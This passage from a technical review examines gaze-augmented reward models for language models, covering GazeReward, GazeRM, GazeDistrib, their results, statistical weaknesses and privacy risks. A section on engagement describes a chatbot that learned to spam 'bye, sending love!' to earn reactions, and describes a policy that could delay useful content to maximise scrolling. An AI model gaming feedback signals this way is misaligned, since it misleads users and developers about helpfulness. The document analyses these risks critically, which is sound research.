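This could still be worthwhile for a popular chatbot. Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up, and mouse movements take almost no effort to log. As with ordinary labels, though, more data would not correct a consistent bias, such as a tendency to favour whichever response needs more scrolling. A model could also predict gaze from the text, so that nobody has to read the new responses.

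### What else gaze reveals

People who agree to share which answer they prefer may not expect a recording of their eye movements to reveal anything else about them. Some of the measures Bondar and colleagues used come from research on predicting people's native language and language proficiency from how they read. A recording of someone reading about an illness could also show which symptoms they kept returning to.

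An ethics board approved the IFLLM study, and workers consented. The researchers did not store video, and they removed workers' identifiers before releasing the data. They warn that their results could encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without consent. This risk is more immediate for mouse movements, because a browser asks permission before a website can use the camera but not before it logs the mouse.

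Zhang and colleagues warn that employers could use gaze to monitor programmers. They released only totals for each type of code and each common sequence, which makes participants harder to identify. Methods that need only averages can protect people this way, but a classifier that predicts each person's choice cannot, because it needs that person's recording.

### Holding attention without being useful

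Recommender systems, which choose the videos, articles and products people see, have relied on behaviour for much longer than language models have. Their designers often use dwell time, the time someone spends on an item. *Reweighting Clicks with Dwell Time in Recommendation* (2022) gives more weight to clicks that lead to a proper read, and reports better results in a live system. It assumes that people need a minimum time to get anything from an item, and that extra time beyond that minimum means less and less.

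Dwell time can also mislead in both directions. *Analysis of Short Dwell Time in Relation to User Interest* (2020) examines logs from a news app and argues that a short visit does not always mean low quality or low interest. Someone who wants to know whether a dog and a cat can share a food bowl may be satisfied with an answer that takes three seconds to read.

Long visits can be a sign of hesitation. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes experiments on a Chinese video platform with tens of millions of users. When the recommender treated signs that users were merely tolerating a video as a separate signal, more users kept coming back, but they spent less time watching. The paper suggests that the lost time may have been mostly indecision. A system that maximised viewing time would have rejected this change, even though it seems to have made people more loyal.

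Chatbots trained on users' reactions have already learned to exploit those reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a model to earn more "Love Reactions" from users. People had often given these to friendly farewells, and the model began to overuse phrases such as "bye, sending love!" In the version that gave the reactions the most weight, the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent, and the model sometimes said the word repeatedly. Giving the reactions less weight prevented the repetition.

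Optimising too hard can even reduce the engagement a company wants. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how Meta trained chatbots for social conversation over 15 versions. A reward model trained on user conversations scored version 12's responses higher than the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time, the highest rate of any release. But in a live test, a measure of how much people used the chatbot fell by 2.9 percent. Meta now treats a rate above 65 percent as a warning.

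The features in IFLLM would be easy to exploit in the same way. Since reading further into a response predicts that people prefer it, a policy could score well by leaving the useful part until the end. For example, it could put several paragraphs about the history of pets before the advice to introduce the dog and the cat slowly. IFLLM's models did not do this, but they learned from a fixed set of responses, so training could not reward them for finding new ways to keep people scrolling.

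One safeguard is to keep surveying some users. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) compares content that people consume but do not value to junk food, and proposes surveys to detect it. If changes that increase engagement also lower users' satisfaction, the platform should rely less on engagement. A chatbot developer could likewise collect explicit preferences from a small random sample of users after each round of training, and stop using mouse or gaze data once the data no longer predict those preferences.

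## How synthetic gaze is generated and used in reward models

Because the policy keeps generating new responses during reinforcement learning, several research groups have used synthetic gaze instead of recorded gaze. A small model trained on recordings of people reading other texts predicts how long a reader would look at each word of a new response.

Recording gaze for an existing preference dataset would also take a lot of work. Each participant in the OASST-ETC study judged 30 pairs of responses. At that rate, reading just one pair for each of UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts would require more than 2,100 people. In their report on the study, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues write that precise eye trackers are expensive, that recordings raise privacy concerns, and that gaze is generally unavailable once a model is in use.

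One way to avoid the last problem is to use gaze only during training. A model learns to predict gaze alongside its main task, and afterwards it needs only text. The systems described below instead keep a separate gaze predictor and run it on each new text.

### Two gaze predictors

Some predictors generate a full scanpath, the sequence of points where a reader's eyes would land. *Eyettention II* (Deng, Ding et al., 2026), for example, predicts which word the eyes land on, where within the word they land, and how long they stay. GazeReward, the first reward model to use synthetic gaze, relies on simpler predictors that estimate only summary measures for each token, such as total reading time (TRT).

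Xinting Huang and Nora Hollenstein built the smaller of the two predictors, which has 17.5 million parameters, for *Long-Range Language Modeling with Selective Cache* (2023). An embedding layer from the T5 language model turns each token into a list of numbers. A BiLSTM, a network that processes a sequence both forwards and backwards, adds information about the surrounding words, and a small final network outputs the TRT. Huang and Hollenstein trained the predictor on four collections of eye-tracking recordings: Dundee, GECO, ZuCo 1 and ZuCo 2. Dundee and GECO, the two largest, contain about 2,400 sentences each, read by 20 and 23 people respectively. The texts include newspaper articles, a novel and film reviews, but no chatbot responses.

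People read at different speeds in different studies, so Huang and Hollenstein divided each reading time by the average for its collection. They then sorted the results into groups of nearly equal size and trained this predictor to output the group number instead of a time in milliseconds. With ten groups, a word in the slowest tenth would get a 10 whether people spent 0.6 seconds on it or two seconds. The mean squared error on held-out text was 4.02, which seems to correspond to an error of about two groups.

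The larger predictor comes from *TorontoCL at CMCL 2021 Shared Task* (Li and Rudzicz, 2021), an entry in a competition to predict human reading patterns. It is RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, plus one layer that outputs five measures for each token: TRT, first fixation duration, go-past time, the number of fixations, and the proportion of readers who look at the word. Li and Rudzicz trained the model first on Provo, a set of 189 sentences with recordings from 84 readers, and then on 800 sentences from the two ZuCo collections.

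All five measures run from 0 to 100. The predicted proportion of readers who looked at a word was off by 10.8 points on average, so if 60 percent looked at it, a typical prediction might be 49 or 71. The average error was 4.0 for the number of fixations and 1.6 for TRT. These figures don't show which measure is easiest to predict, because some measures vary much more from word to word than others.

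### GazeReward step by step

Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, introduced GazeReward, which gives an otherwise ordinary reward model the predicted gaze as extra input. Suppose the prompt about introducing a dog to a cat, together with one response, comes to 100 tokens in the gaze predictor and 96 in the reward model. GazeReward then works as follows:

1. The gaze predictor processes the prompt and response together and outputs its measures for each token. With all five measures, this gives 100 rows of five numbers.
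2. A small network called the projector expands each row to 128 numbers and then to 4,096. Llama 3 8B's text embeddings have the same length, so the projector's output, the gaze embedding, has the right format for the reward model.
3. GazeReward joins the gaze embeddings to the text embeddings in one of two ways. Concatenation puts the 100 gaze embeddings in front of the 96 text embeddings, with a marker at each end of the gaze block, for a total of 198. Addition adds each token's gaze embedding to its text embedding, number by number, so the input still has 96.
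4. The reward model processes this input and outputs a single score. After scoring both responses, training lowers the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

The gaze predictor stays fixed during training, which adjusts the projector, the reward model's embedding and output layers, and a small set of added weights. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues note in the published version of the paper that a model with gaze has slightly more parameters than one without, and that the projector accounts for about half a million of the extra parameters.

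### Matching tokens between models

Addition works only if each gaze embedding has a matching text embedding, but the predictor and the reward model split words into tokens differently. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues identify which tokens in each model belong to the same word, then transfer the gaze values from the predictor's tokens to the reward model's.

| | Gaze predictor | Reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
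| Tokens | Astro, photo, graphy | line break, Ast, roph, ot, ography |
| TRT from the smaller predictor | 11.23, 11.49, 10.16 | 6.58 for each token |
| TRT from the larger predictor | 24.53, 0, 0 | 24.53, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The smaller predictor gives a value to every part of a word. GazeReward adds these values and divides the total equally among the reward model's tokens, so 32.88 becomes five values of 6.58. The larger predictor learned from data in which only the first token of each word had a value, so GazeReward puts the whole amount on the first token. In this example, the matching counts the line break before the word as part of the word, so the line break receives a fifth of the reading time from the smaller predictor and all of it from the larger one.

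Chat models also use special tokens to mark who is speaking. GazeReward removes these before predicting gaze, then assigns them a value of zero. The larger predictor uses RoBERTa, which can process only 512 tokens at a time, so GazeReward splits longer conversations into segments that overlap by 50 tokens and blends the predictions where they overlap.

### Results on OASST1 and HelpSteer2

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B. They took English prompts from OASST1 and paired the two responses that differed most in rank, which gave 6,567 training pairs and 416 test pairs. They also used 5,938 training pairs and 364 test pairs from HelpSteer2, treating the response with the higher helpfulness rating as the chosen one. The baseline was the same reward model trained on the same pairs without gaze.

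The table gives Llama 3 8B's percentage accuracy on the test pairs, averaged over three training runs. "TRT only" uses the smaller predictor, and the other combinations use the larger one.

| Gaze measures | How they were joined | OASST1 | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (baseline) | – | 65.5 | 53.3 |
| TRT only | concatenation | 69.3 | 59.1 |
| All five | concatenation | 71.5 | 60.3 |
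| TRT and first fixation | concatenation | 71.2 | 57.9 |
| TRT only | addition | 68.9 | 62.4 |
| All five | addition | 69.5 | 58.6 |
| TRT and first fixation | addition | 68.3 | 59.3 |

The best version gained 6.0 points on OASST1 and 9.1 on HelpSteer2. The paper reports these gains as 9.2 and 17.0 percent of the baseline, and its claim of gains "over 10%" is also relative to the baseline. It marks five of the six HelpSteer2 gains in the table as statistically significant, but none of the OASST1 gains. On OASST1, the baseline had a standard deviation of 2.1 points across runs.

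Gaze also improved the other two models. The best accuracy for the instruction-tuned Llama rose from 65.9 to 70.2 percent on OASST1 and from 54.7 to 62.3 percent on HelpSteer2. For Mistral, it rose from 66.3 to 71.0 percent on OASST1 and from 54.1 to 58.7 percent on HelpSteer2. The researchers tested Mistral only with concatenation because its tokenizer lacked functions needed to match tokens.

The tables contain 30 results with gaze across both datasets and all three models, and every one is above its baseline. But the paper's text mentions cases in which using all five measures lowered accuracy. It also says that adding the other three measures to TRT and first fixation duration helped only once, and concludes that reading times matter most. In the tables, adding those three measures raised accuracy in six of ten comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.7 points.

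Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found that concatenating the embeddings gave more consistent results than adding them, and suggest that the markers around the gaze block help the model process the two kinds of input. However, addition gave the two highest scores on HelpSteer2, both with TRT from the smaller predictor. The researchers think this predictor did well partly because it learned from group numbers instead of raw durations.

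### Results on RewardBench

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also tested their OASST1-trained reward models on RewardBench, the benchmark NVIDIA used to compare written reasons with ratings. The table shows the best result for each way of incorporating gaze.

| Reward model | No gaze | Concatenation | Addition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 46.9 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.9 | 58.5 | 56.6 |
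| Mistral 7B | 41.2 | 60.5 | not tested |

Mistral's score rose by 19.3 points, which the paper reports as a gain of 46.9 percent. Two of the three baselines, including Mistral's, were below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues attribute the low baselines to small models and little training data, and say they did not intend to compare their results with those of larger reward models.

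They left open whether a reward model that predicts labels better would also train a better policy.

### Training a policy with GazeRM

Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025) took up that question in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*. They rebuilt GazeReward with Mistral 7B, all five measures and concatenation, and used its scores to train policies with PPO and GRPO. They call this method GazeRM.

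Because the policy's responses are new, the gaze predictor has to process each one before the reward model can score it. Galliamov and colleagues consider the added computation negligible. Even the larger predictor has less than 2 percent as many parameters as a 7-billion-parameter policy.

### Dividing one reward among the tokens

The same paper introduces a second method, GazeDistrib, which uses an ordinary reward model and changes only how the policy receives the score. Normally the policy receives one score for the whole response. If the advice to introduce the dog and the cat slowly scores well, the score doesn't show which words raised it, and it may take many responses to identify them. In 2024, Alex Chan and colleagues had sped up training by dividing the score among the tokens according to the reward model's attention weights, the numbers inside a transformer that control how much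 each token contributes to the processing of others. GazeDistrib divides the score according to predicted reading time instead.

For a response with n tokens, a total score R and predicted reading times t₁ to tₙ, the reward for token i is

$$r_i = R\,\frac{e^{t_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{t_j}}$$

This is a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Suppose a response has three tokens with predicted times of 0, 1 and 2, and the reward model gives the response a score of 1.2.

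| Predicted time t | Exponential of t | Share of the reward | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

The token with the longest predicted time receives two-thirds of the reward. If the score were −1.2, that token would receive two-thirds of the penalty. A longer predicted time therefore increases a token's share of the score but doesn't determine whether that share is positive or negative.

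The shares depend only on the differences between the predicted times, so times of 10, 11 and 12 would give the same shares. The units also matter, because a scale that doubled every number would make the times 0, 2 and 4 and raise the last token's share from 0.67 to 0.87.

Galliamov and colleagues suggest that GazeDistrib speeds up training because the tokens with long predicted times, mainly nouns and verbs, carry the most information.

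### How much faster training was

Galliamov and colleagues trained two policies of about 7 billion parameters, a Llama model on prompts from HH-RLHF and a Mistral model on prompts from OASST2, the successor to OASST1. GazeRM and the baseline use different reward models, so their training scores are not comparable. The researchers therefore graded every policy with a separate reward model that was not used in training. That model scores the preferred response higher in 69 percent of HH-RLHF's validation pairs.

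The final score below is how much the policy improved over its starting point, according to the separate reward model. Training has converged when further steps no longer improve the policy much. All figures are averages over three PPO runs.

| Method | Llama: steps to converge | Llama: final score | Mistral: steps to converge | Mistral: final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 41.4 | 1.09 ± 0.08 | 53.4 | 1.21 ± 0.15 |
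| GazeRM | 28.3 | 1.19 ± 0.10 | 29.2 | 1.10 ± 0.31 |
| GazeDistrib | 22.3 | 1.22 ± 0.12 | 30.6 | 1.16 ± 0.25 |

GazeDistrib needed 54 percent as many training steps as the baseline for Llama and 57 percent for Mistral. GazeRM needed 68 percent for Llama and 55 percent for Mistral. The final scores were slightly higher than the baseline for Llama and slightly lower for Mistral, but all the differences were within the reported error. Galliamov and colleagues conclude that gaze mainly speeds up training and does little to improve the finished policy.

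The researchers' claim that training was 1.5 to 2 times faster applies to PPO. With GRPO, the gaze methods were about 1.3 times faster, needing roughly three-quarters of the usual steps. The researchers did not test DPO.

### Spreading predicted gaze over nearby words

GazeReward assigns all of a word's reading time to that word, although people also take in nearby text while looking at it, more of it to the right than to the left. To account for this, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, added a step between the gaze predictor and the projector that spreads each token's predicted TRT over its neighbours.

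The amount that token i receives from token j depends on a weight, which shrinks with the distance between them:

$$k_{j\to i} = \exp\left(-\frac{(i-j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here σ is the width of the spread. It takes one value, σ_left, for tokens to the left of j and another, σ_right, for token j itself and those to its right. Each token's weights are then divided by their sum, so that spreading its TRT does not change the total. The new value for token i is the sum of everything it receives:

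$$g_i = \sum_{j} \text{TRT}_j\,\frac{k_{j\to i}}{\sum_{m} k_{j\to m}}$$

Both widths start at 1.0, and training adjusts them together with the rest of the reward model. For Llama 3 8B with concatenation on OASST1, they ended at an average of 0.80 on the left and 3.47 on the right. Suppose the predictor gives "percent" a TRT of 10 in "70 percent of homes have trouble", and each word is one token. With those widths, the 10 units would be spread like this:

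| Token | 70 | percent | of | homes | have | trouble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of the TRT | 1.02 | 2.24 | 2.15 | 1.90 | 1.54 | 1.15 |

Less than a quarter of the reading time for "percent" stays on that word, and most of the rest goes to the words that follow it. The reading times for the other words spread in the same way.

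Lee and colleagues tested this on OASST1, HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback. Their baseline, GazeReward with TRT from the smaller predictor, already includes synthetic gaze. They did not train a reward model without gaze, so their results measure the benefit of spreading the gaze rather than the benefit of using it. The baseline accuracy for Llama 3 8B with concatenation on OASST1 is 69.2 percent, close to the 69.3 percent in the original GazeReward paper.

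| Dataset | Reward model and joining method | Accuracy without spreading | Accuracy with spreading | Left width | Right width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B Instruct, concatenation | 68.4 | 74.7 | 1.62 | 2.25 |
| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B, concatenation | 69.2 | 74.8 | 0.80 | 3.47 |
| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B Instruct, addition | 70.3 | 71.9 | 0.58 | 1.99 |
| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B, addition | 69.3 | 71.2 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
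| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B, concatenation | 59.5 | 62.6 | 3.18 | 1.85 |
| UltraFeedback | Llama 3 8B, concatenation | 65.7 | 74.2 | 1.48 | 3.79 |

Average accuracy over six runs rose in all six settings. The largest gain, 8.6 points, was on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 made the judgments. Results also varied less between runs in most settings. With concatenation on OASST1, the standard deviation for Llama 3 8B fell from 4.9 to 1.3 points. Lee and colleagues suggest that spreading the reading times limits the harm when the predictor gives a single token far too high a value.

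The right width was larger on every dataset except HelpSteer2. Lee and colleagues think this may be because HelpSteer2 has only two responses per prompt. On the other datasets they could choose the best and worst of several responses, which gave pairs with a clearer difference in quality.

They also tested which part of the method matters, using Llama 3 8B with concatenation on OASST1.

| How the reading time was spread | Accuracy |
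| --- | --- |
| Not spread | 69.2 |
| Evenly, over one token to the left and four to the right | 70.2 |
| Fixed widths, four times wider on the right | 71.5 |
| One learned width for both sides | 74.2 |
| Separate learned widths | 74.8 |

Most of the gain came from letting the model learn how far to spread the reading times. Using a separate width for each side added only 0.6 points, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge is small compared with the variation between runs.

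They see a link between the shape the model learned and human reading. They compared that shape with OB1-reader, which simulates how people divide their visual attention among nearby words. Spreading with separate learned widths for the left and right ranked the positions around the fixated word much as the simulation did, with a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.90 for equal widths and 0.46 without spreading. The simulation's spread is four times wider on the right, a ratio its designers took from research on human readers. The reward model's average widths on OASST1, learned only from preference labels, had a similar ratio of 4.3 to 1.

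## Whether synthetic gaze adds information about people

A gaze predictor like the ones in GazeReward takes only text as input. If two annotators compared the same pair of answers, and one checked every line while the other stopped after a sentence, the predictor would produce identical gaze for both. The reward model already receives the same text, so it is not obvious what the predicted gaze could add.

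### Conditional mutual information

Information theory gives an exact answer. Let X be the prompt and both responses, Y the annotator's choice, and G the gaze. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. A choice that could equally well go either way has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain choice has an entropy of 0. The conditional mutual information between Y and G is the average amount by which knowing the gaze reduces uncertainty about the choice for someone who already knows the text:

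$$I(Y;G\mid X) = H(Y\mid X) - H(Y\mid X,G)$$

Synthetic gaze is the output of a fixed function, G = f(X). Anyone who knows X can run the predictor and obtain G, so G leaves their uncertainty unchanged:

$$H(Y\mid X,f(X)) = H(Y\mid X) \quad\Rightarrow\quad I(Y;G\mid X)=0$$

Some predictors generate scanpaths partly at random, but the result is the same, because the random numbers have no connection with the annotator.

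Recorded gaze can add information about annotators' choices that predicted gaze does not. Suppose 69 percent of annotators choose the slow introduction, which leaves 0.89 bits of uncertainty about any one choice. An eye tracker shows that half of all the annotators read the sentence with the invented statistic. Those who read it choose the slow introduction 88 percent of the time, and the others choose it 50 percent of the time. Knowing who read the sentence lowers the average uncertainty to 0.76 bits, so the recording provides 0.13 bits of information about the choice. A gaze predictor would give the sentence the same reading time for every annotator, so the uncertainty would stay at 0.89 bits.

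### How predicted gaze could still help

Synthetic gaze is computed from the text, so it has no mutual information with the choice once the text is given. It therefore cannot help a reward model that has already learned exactly how choices depend on the text, but it might help real reward models, which have not. A word count is also a function of the text, yet supplying it could raise the accuracy of a reward model trained on a few thousand pairs, which may have only a rough measure of length.

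Predicted reading time could help in the same way if annotators dislike text that is hard to read. The predictor has learned from gaze recordings which words slow people down, while the reward model would have to infer this from preference labels. The recordings come from people other than the annotators. GazeReward's smaller predictor learned from about 70 readers and its larger one from about 110, none of whom were comparing chatbot responses.

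A shortcut like this should help less as labels accumulate, because a reward model trained on enough pairs can learn the same thing without it. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used only one amount of training data from each dataset in the GazeReward paper, so their results don't show whether the benefit shrinks with more labels.

Lee and colleagues got their largest gain from spreading predicted gaze on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. GPT-4 has no eye movements, so the gain cannot come from modeling the judge's gaze more accurately. The spread-out gaze may have given the reward model a useful text feature or made it easier to train.

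### Other explanations for the gains

Adding gaze to a reward model also changes several other things. For example, the projector adds about half a million parameters. This probably matters little, since GazeReward also trains Llama 3 8B's embedding layer, which has about a thousand times as many.

Concatenation roughly doubles the length of the input, which gives the reward model more room for intermediate calculations. It also gives the model information about the whole response before the text itself. Llama and Mistral process text from left to right, so they cannot otherwise use later words while processing earlier ones, but both gaze predictors process it in both directions. The addition method also raised accuracy on both datasets without using extra tokens, so a longer input cannot explain all of the gains.

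Another possibility is regularisation, which keeps a model from memorising its training data. During training, the projector randomly sets 10 percent of its numbers to zero at one stage and 30 percent at another. This noise reaches the reward model along with the gaze, and could help when there are only about 6,000 training pairs.

Lee and colleagues' tests suggest that the exact position of the gaze matters little. When their reward model learned a single blur width for both sides of a word, the width averaged 3.28 tokens. At that width, only about 12 percent of each word's predicted reading time would stay on that word in a long text. Accuracy was still five points higher than when every word kept all of its own time. If the reward model needed to know which particular words people look at, this much blurring should have lowered its accuracy. The blurred values still show which passages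 take longer to read, so human reading may have contributed something.

Reading time also depends on properties of words that anyone can measure without an eye tracker. In the OASST-ETC recordings, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found that word length correlated with the number of fixations at 0.46 and with first fixation duration at 0.39. They also cite earlier work linking reading times to word frequency. The chosen responses had longer words on average, so predicted reading times could give a reward model information about the label that it could also get from word length.

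### Controls that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test these explanations by feeding the projector something other than gaze and training the reward model in the same way.

| Input to the projector | What it preserves | What it removes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same number for every token | parameters, extra tokens and noise from the projector | all differences between words |
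| Random numbers with the same average and spread as gaze | the same, plus variation between tokens | any link with the text |
| The response's own gaze, shuffled among its words | the average and spread of its reading times | which words take longest |
| Word length and frequency | two simple causes of long reading times | whatever else the predictor learned from readers |

If predicted gaze clearly outperformed all four alternatives, the advantage would probably come from information about how people read. A developer wouldn't need the gaze predictor if word length and frequency worked equally well.

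The GazeReward paper and its appendices report none of these controls, and neither do Lee and colleagues. Galliamov and colleagues' learning curves compare their two methods with ordinary PPO. GazeDistrib gives more of the reward to tokens with long predicted reading times, so a control could distribute the reward according to word length or at random. Distributing the reward unevenly might speed up training even if how it was distributed had nothing to do with reading.

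Such controls mattered in the experiments with recorded signals. In one test on code, random weights gave most of the benefit of gaze. Fixations from the wrong image gave almost the same accuracy as fixations from the right one. The EEG recordings, however, did better than random numbers.

### How large and how certain the gains are

GazeReward's headline gains come from the best of several versions, and the best version's score is usually partly due to chance. The average over all versions is a fairer estimate of the gain.

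| Reward model | Dataset | Accuracy without gaze | Average accuracy with gaze | Average gain (points) | Best gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | OASST1 | 65.9 | 69.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | OASST1 | 65.5 | 69.8 | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| Mistral 7B | OASST1 | 66.3 | 69.6 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | HelpSteer2 | 54.7 | 60.4 | 5.7 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | HelpSteer2 | 53.3 | 59.6 | 6.3 | 9.1 |
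| Mistral 7B | HelpSteer2 | 54.1 | 57.4 | 3.3 | 4.6 |

The 30 results with gaze share only six baselines and two test sets, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 30 independent results would be. If one baseline is two points too low by chance, the measured effect of gaze is two points too high in every comparison with that baseline.

The test sets are also small. Baseline accuracy has a standard error of 2.3 points on OASST1, with 416 pairs, and 2.6 points on HelpSteer2, with 364. Averaging three training runs does not remove this error, because every run uses the same test pairs. Some of it cancels out when two models are compared on the same pairs. If one model is right and the other wrong on a quarter of the OASST1 pairs, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The best gain of 6.0 points would then be fairly convincing on its own,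 but it is weaker evidence because it is the largest of six.

Results also vary between training runs, probably more than the GazeReward paper suggests. Lee and colleagues repeated part of its experiment as their baseline, with six runs instead of three.

| Reward model, joining method and dataset | GazeReward paper | Lee and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, concatenation, OASST1 | 69.0 ± 0.4 | 68.4 ± 3.9 |
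| Llama 3 8B, concatenation, OASST1 | 69.3 ± 0.6 | 69.2 ± 4.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, concatenation, HelpSteer2 | 59.1 ± 0.2 | 59.5 ± 3.7 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, addition, OASST1 | 68.9 ± 0.9 | 70.3 ± 1.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, addition, OASST1 | 68.9 ± 1.0 | 69.3 ± 0.8 |

Lee and colleagues' ± figures are standard deviations, and those in the GazeReward paper probably are too, though it does not define them. The two papers report similar spreads for addition, but for concatenation the spread was roughly eight to eighteen times wider in Lee and colleagues' repeat. If the true standard deviation for Llama 3 8B on OASST1 is 4.9 points, three runs would have a standard deviation of 0.6 or less only about 1.5 percent of the time. Lee and colleagues left out the longest 3 to 4 percent of examples, but this seems unlikely to make training so much less stable.

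With the wider spread, the original gain of 3.8 points for this setup has a standard error of about 3.1 points from variation between runs alone. But the two papers report similar average accuracies, so the accuracy with gaze seems reproducible. The accuracy without gaze is less certain because Lee and colleagues did not train a text-only model.

A weak baseline could account for much of the gain on HelpSteer2. All three text-only models scored between 53 and 55 percent, within two standard errors of the chance level of 50 percent, so they may have learned almost nothing. If so, almost any change that helped them start learning would look like a large improvement. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues report that the learning rate affected their results more than any other setting, and they used the same rate for the models with and without gaze. A text-only model might do better with a different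 rate or more training.

On RewardBench, Mistral's baseline scored 41.2 percent, below the 50 percent expected by chance, because its scores tended to favour the wrong response. With 2,985 pairs, the standard error is only about 0.9 points, so the baseline is far too low to be explained by bad luck in the choice of test pairs. Reversing all its verdicts would have given 58.8 percent, only 1.7 points below the best version with gaze. The reported gain of 19.3 points therefore comes mostly from correcting this tendency to favour the wrong response, and the paper does not show how much the direction of the tendency varies between training runs.

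### Recorded and synthetic gaze for the same responses

The OASST-ETC study tests this more directly. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues ran the larger of GazeReward's two predictors on the responses their participants had read, then compared chosen and rejected responses using both recorded and predicted gaze. The table gives each difference in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean higher values for rejected responses, and asterisks mark differences that were not statistically significant.

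| Measure | Recorded, all pairs | Synthetic, all pairs | Recorded, "unanimous" pairs | Synthetic, "unanimous" pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total reading time | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.09* |
| First fixation duration | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.19* |
| Number of fixations | 0.17 | 0.06* | 0.25 | 0.01* |

For the 107 pairs that the paper calls unanimous, recorded gaze differed significantly between chosen and rejected responses on all three measures, while synthetic gaze did not on any. For first fixation duration, this contrast is only a result of the significance threshold, because the two effects are almost the same size and the synthetic one just missed significance (p = 0.051). Across all pairs, synthetic first fixation durations separated the responses slightly better than recorded ones did.

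The gap between the recorded and synthetic effects looks real only for total reading time and the number of fixations, which include rereading. The paper does not test whether the recorded effect is significantly larger for either measure. With 107 pairs, each effect has a standard error of about 0.1, so the gap of 0.17 for total reading time could be due to chance.

The labels came from the original volunteers, so recorded gaze could show only how other readers reacted to the same text. A gaze predictor is designed to estimate those same reactions.

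The synthetic effects also look too small to produce GazeReward's gains. Suppose a text-only reward model is right on 65.5 percent of pairs and then receives the average first fixation duration, which has an effect of 0.22. If this average were independent of the model's existing score, and both were normally distributed, accuracy would rise to about 67.6 percent. GazeReward's average gain for that model was twice this increase. GazeReward receives values for every token, and these may contain a more useful pattern than the average, but the extra gain could also come from the projector or the training process.

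### Poor training or no judging task

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues attribute the weaker synthetic results to the predictor's training. Most of its training sentences came from a set of 800 averaging fewer than 16 tokens each, while the responses in their study averaged 58 words. The predictor may have handled unfamiliar words badly, and the researchers note that the highest reading times differed noticeably between the real and synthetic data.

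The lack of a judging task in the predictor's training data could matter just as much. Someone choosing between two answers may go back to check the claim that 70 percent of homes have trouble, but someone reading it for a general reading study has no reason to. In this comparison, the predictor also processed each response without its prompt, so it could not predict that people would slow down at an answer to the wrong question. GazeReward's predictors receive the prompt, but they too learned from people who were not choosing between responses.

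A researcher could separate the two causes by training the same predictor on different recordings. The EMTeC collection contains the eye movements of people who read text written by language models but did not have to choose between responses. If training on EMTeC made synthetic gaze match the recordings much better, unfamiliar text was probably the main problem. If the match improved only after training on recordings of people judging responses, the task mattered more. Neither kind of training would show what a particular annotator had read, because even a perfect predictor can only estimate how people read on average.

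### Attention weights and human reading

A reward model may already contain much of the information a gaze predictor could add. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues compared their gaze recordings with the attention weights of about 15 language models, including BERT, Llama, Mistral and three reward models. For each response, they ranked the words by how much attention each received inside the model and by how long people looked at it, then measured how well the two rankings matched.

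The rankings were positively correlated, more strongly for total reading time and the number of fixations than for first fixation duration. In most Llama and Mistral models the correlation was highest in the middle and upper layers. The researchers used each model's best layer for their main comparisons, so the reported correlations are somewhat higher than they would be for a layer chosen beforehand.

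Training on preferences did not make the models more like human readers. The original Llama 3.1 generally matched human reading better than either its instruction-tuned version or a reward model built from it. The three reward models matched human reading better when given the prompt along with the response.

Word length probably explains part of the correlation. Tokenizers tend to split long words into several tokens, and the researchers added up the attention to each word's tokens. Long words would therefore tend to receive more attention in the model, and people also look at them for longer.

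These correlations weaken the case that predicted gaze gives a reward model information it lacks. Predicted gaze could still help, because a model may compute which words people look at longest but not use that information when it scores a response, and a separate gaze input might make the information easier to use.

### Newer comparisons

The generated gaze that Bondar and colleagues tested lacked durations, so their results are weak evidence about the reading times that GazeReward uses.

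A newer dataset would allow a better comparison of recorded and synthetic gaze. In *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts*, He, Liu and colleagues recorded people's gaze as they read pairs of passages written by language models, which the readers then evaluated. Researchers could run a gaze predictor on the same passages and identify the choices that recorded gaze predicts better than synthetic gaze. They would need to include the text when predicting choices from either kind of gaze, because recorded gaze also reflects word length and difficulty.

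In *Improving Vision-LLMs with Human Cognitive Signals*, Lopez Cardona, Abadal and Arapakis propose directly comparing real and synthetic gaze as training signals for models that process images as well as text. They plan to track people's eyes during preference annotation and train a gaze predictor on those recordings. Neither of GazeReward's predictors was trained on gaze from people doing this task.

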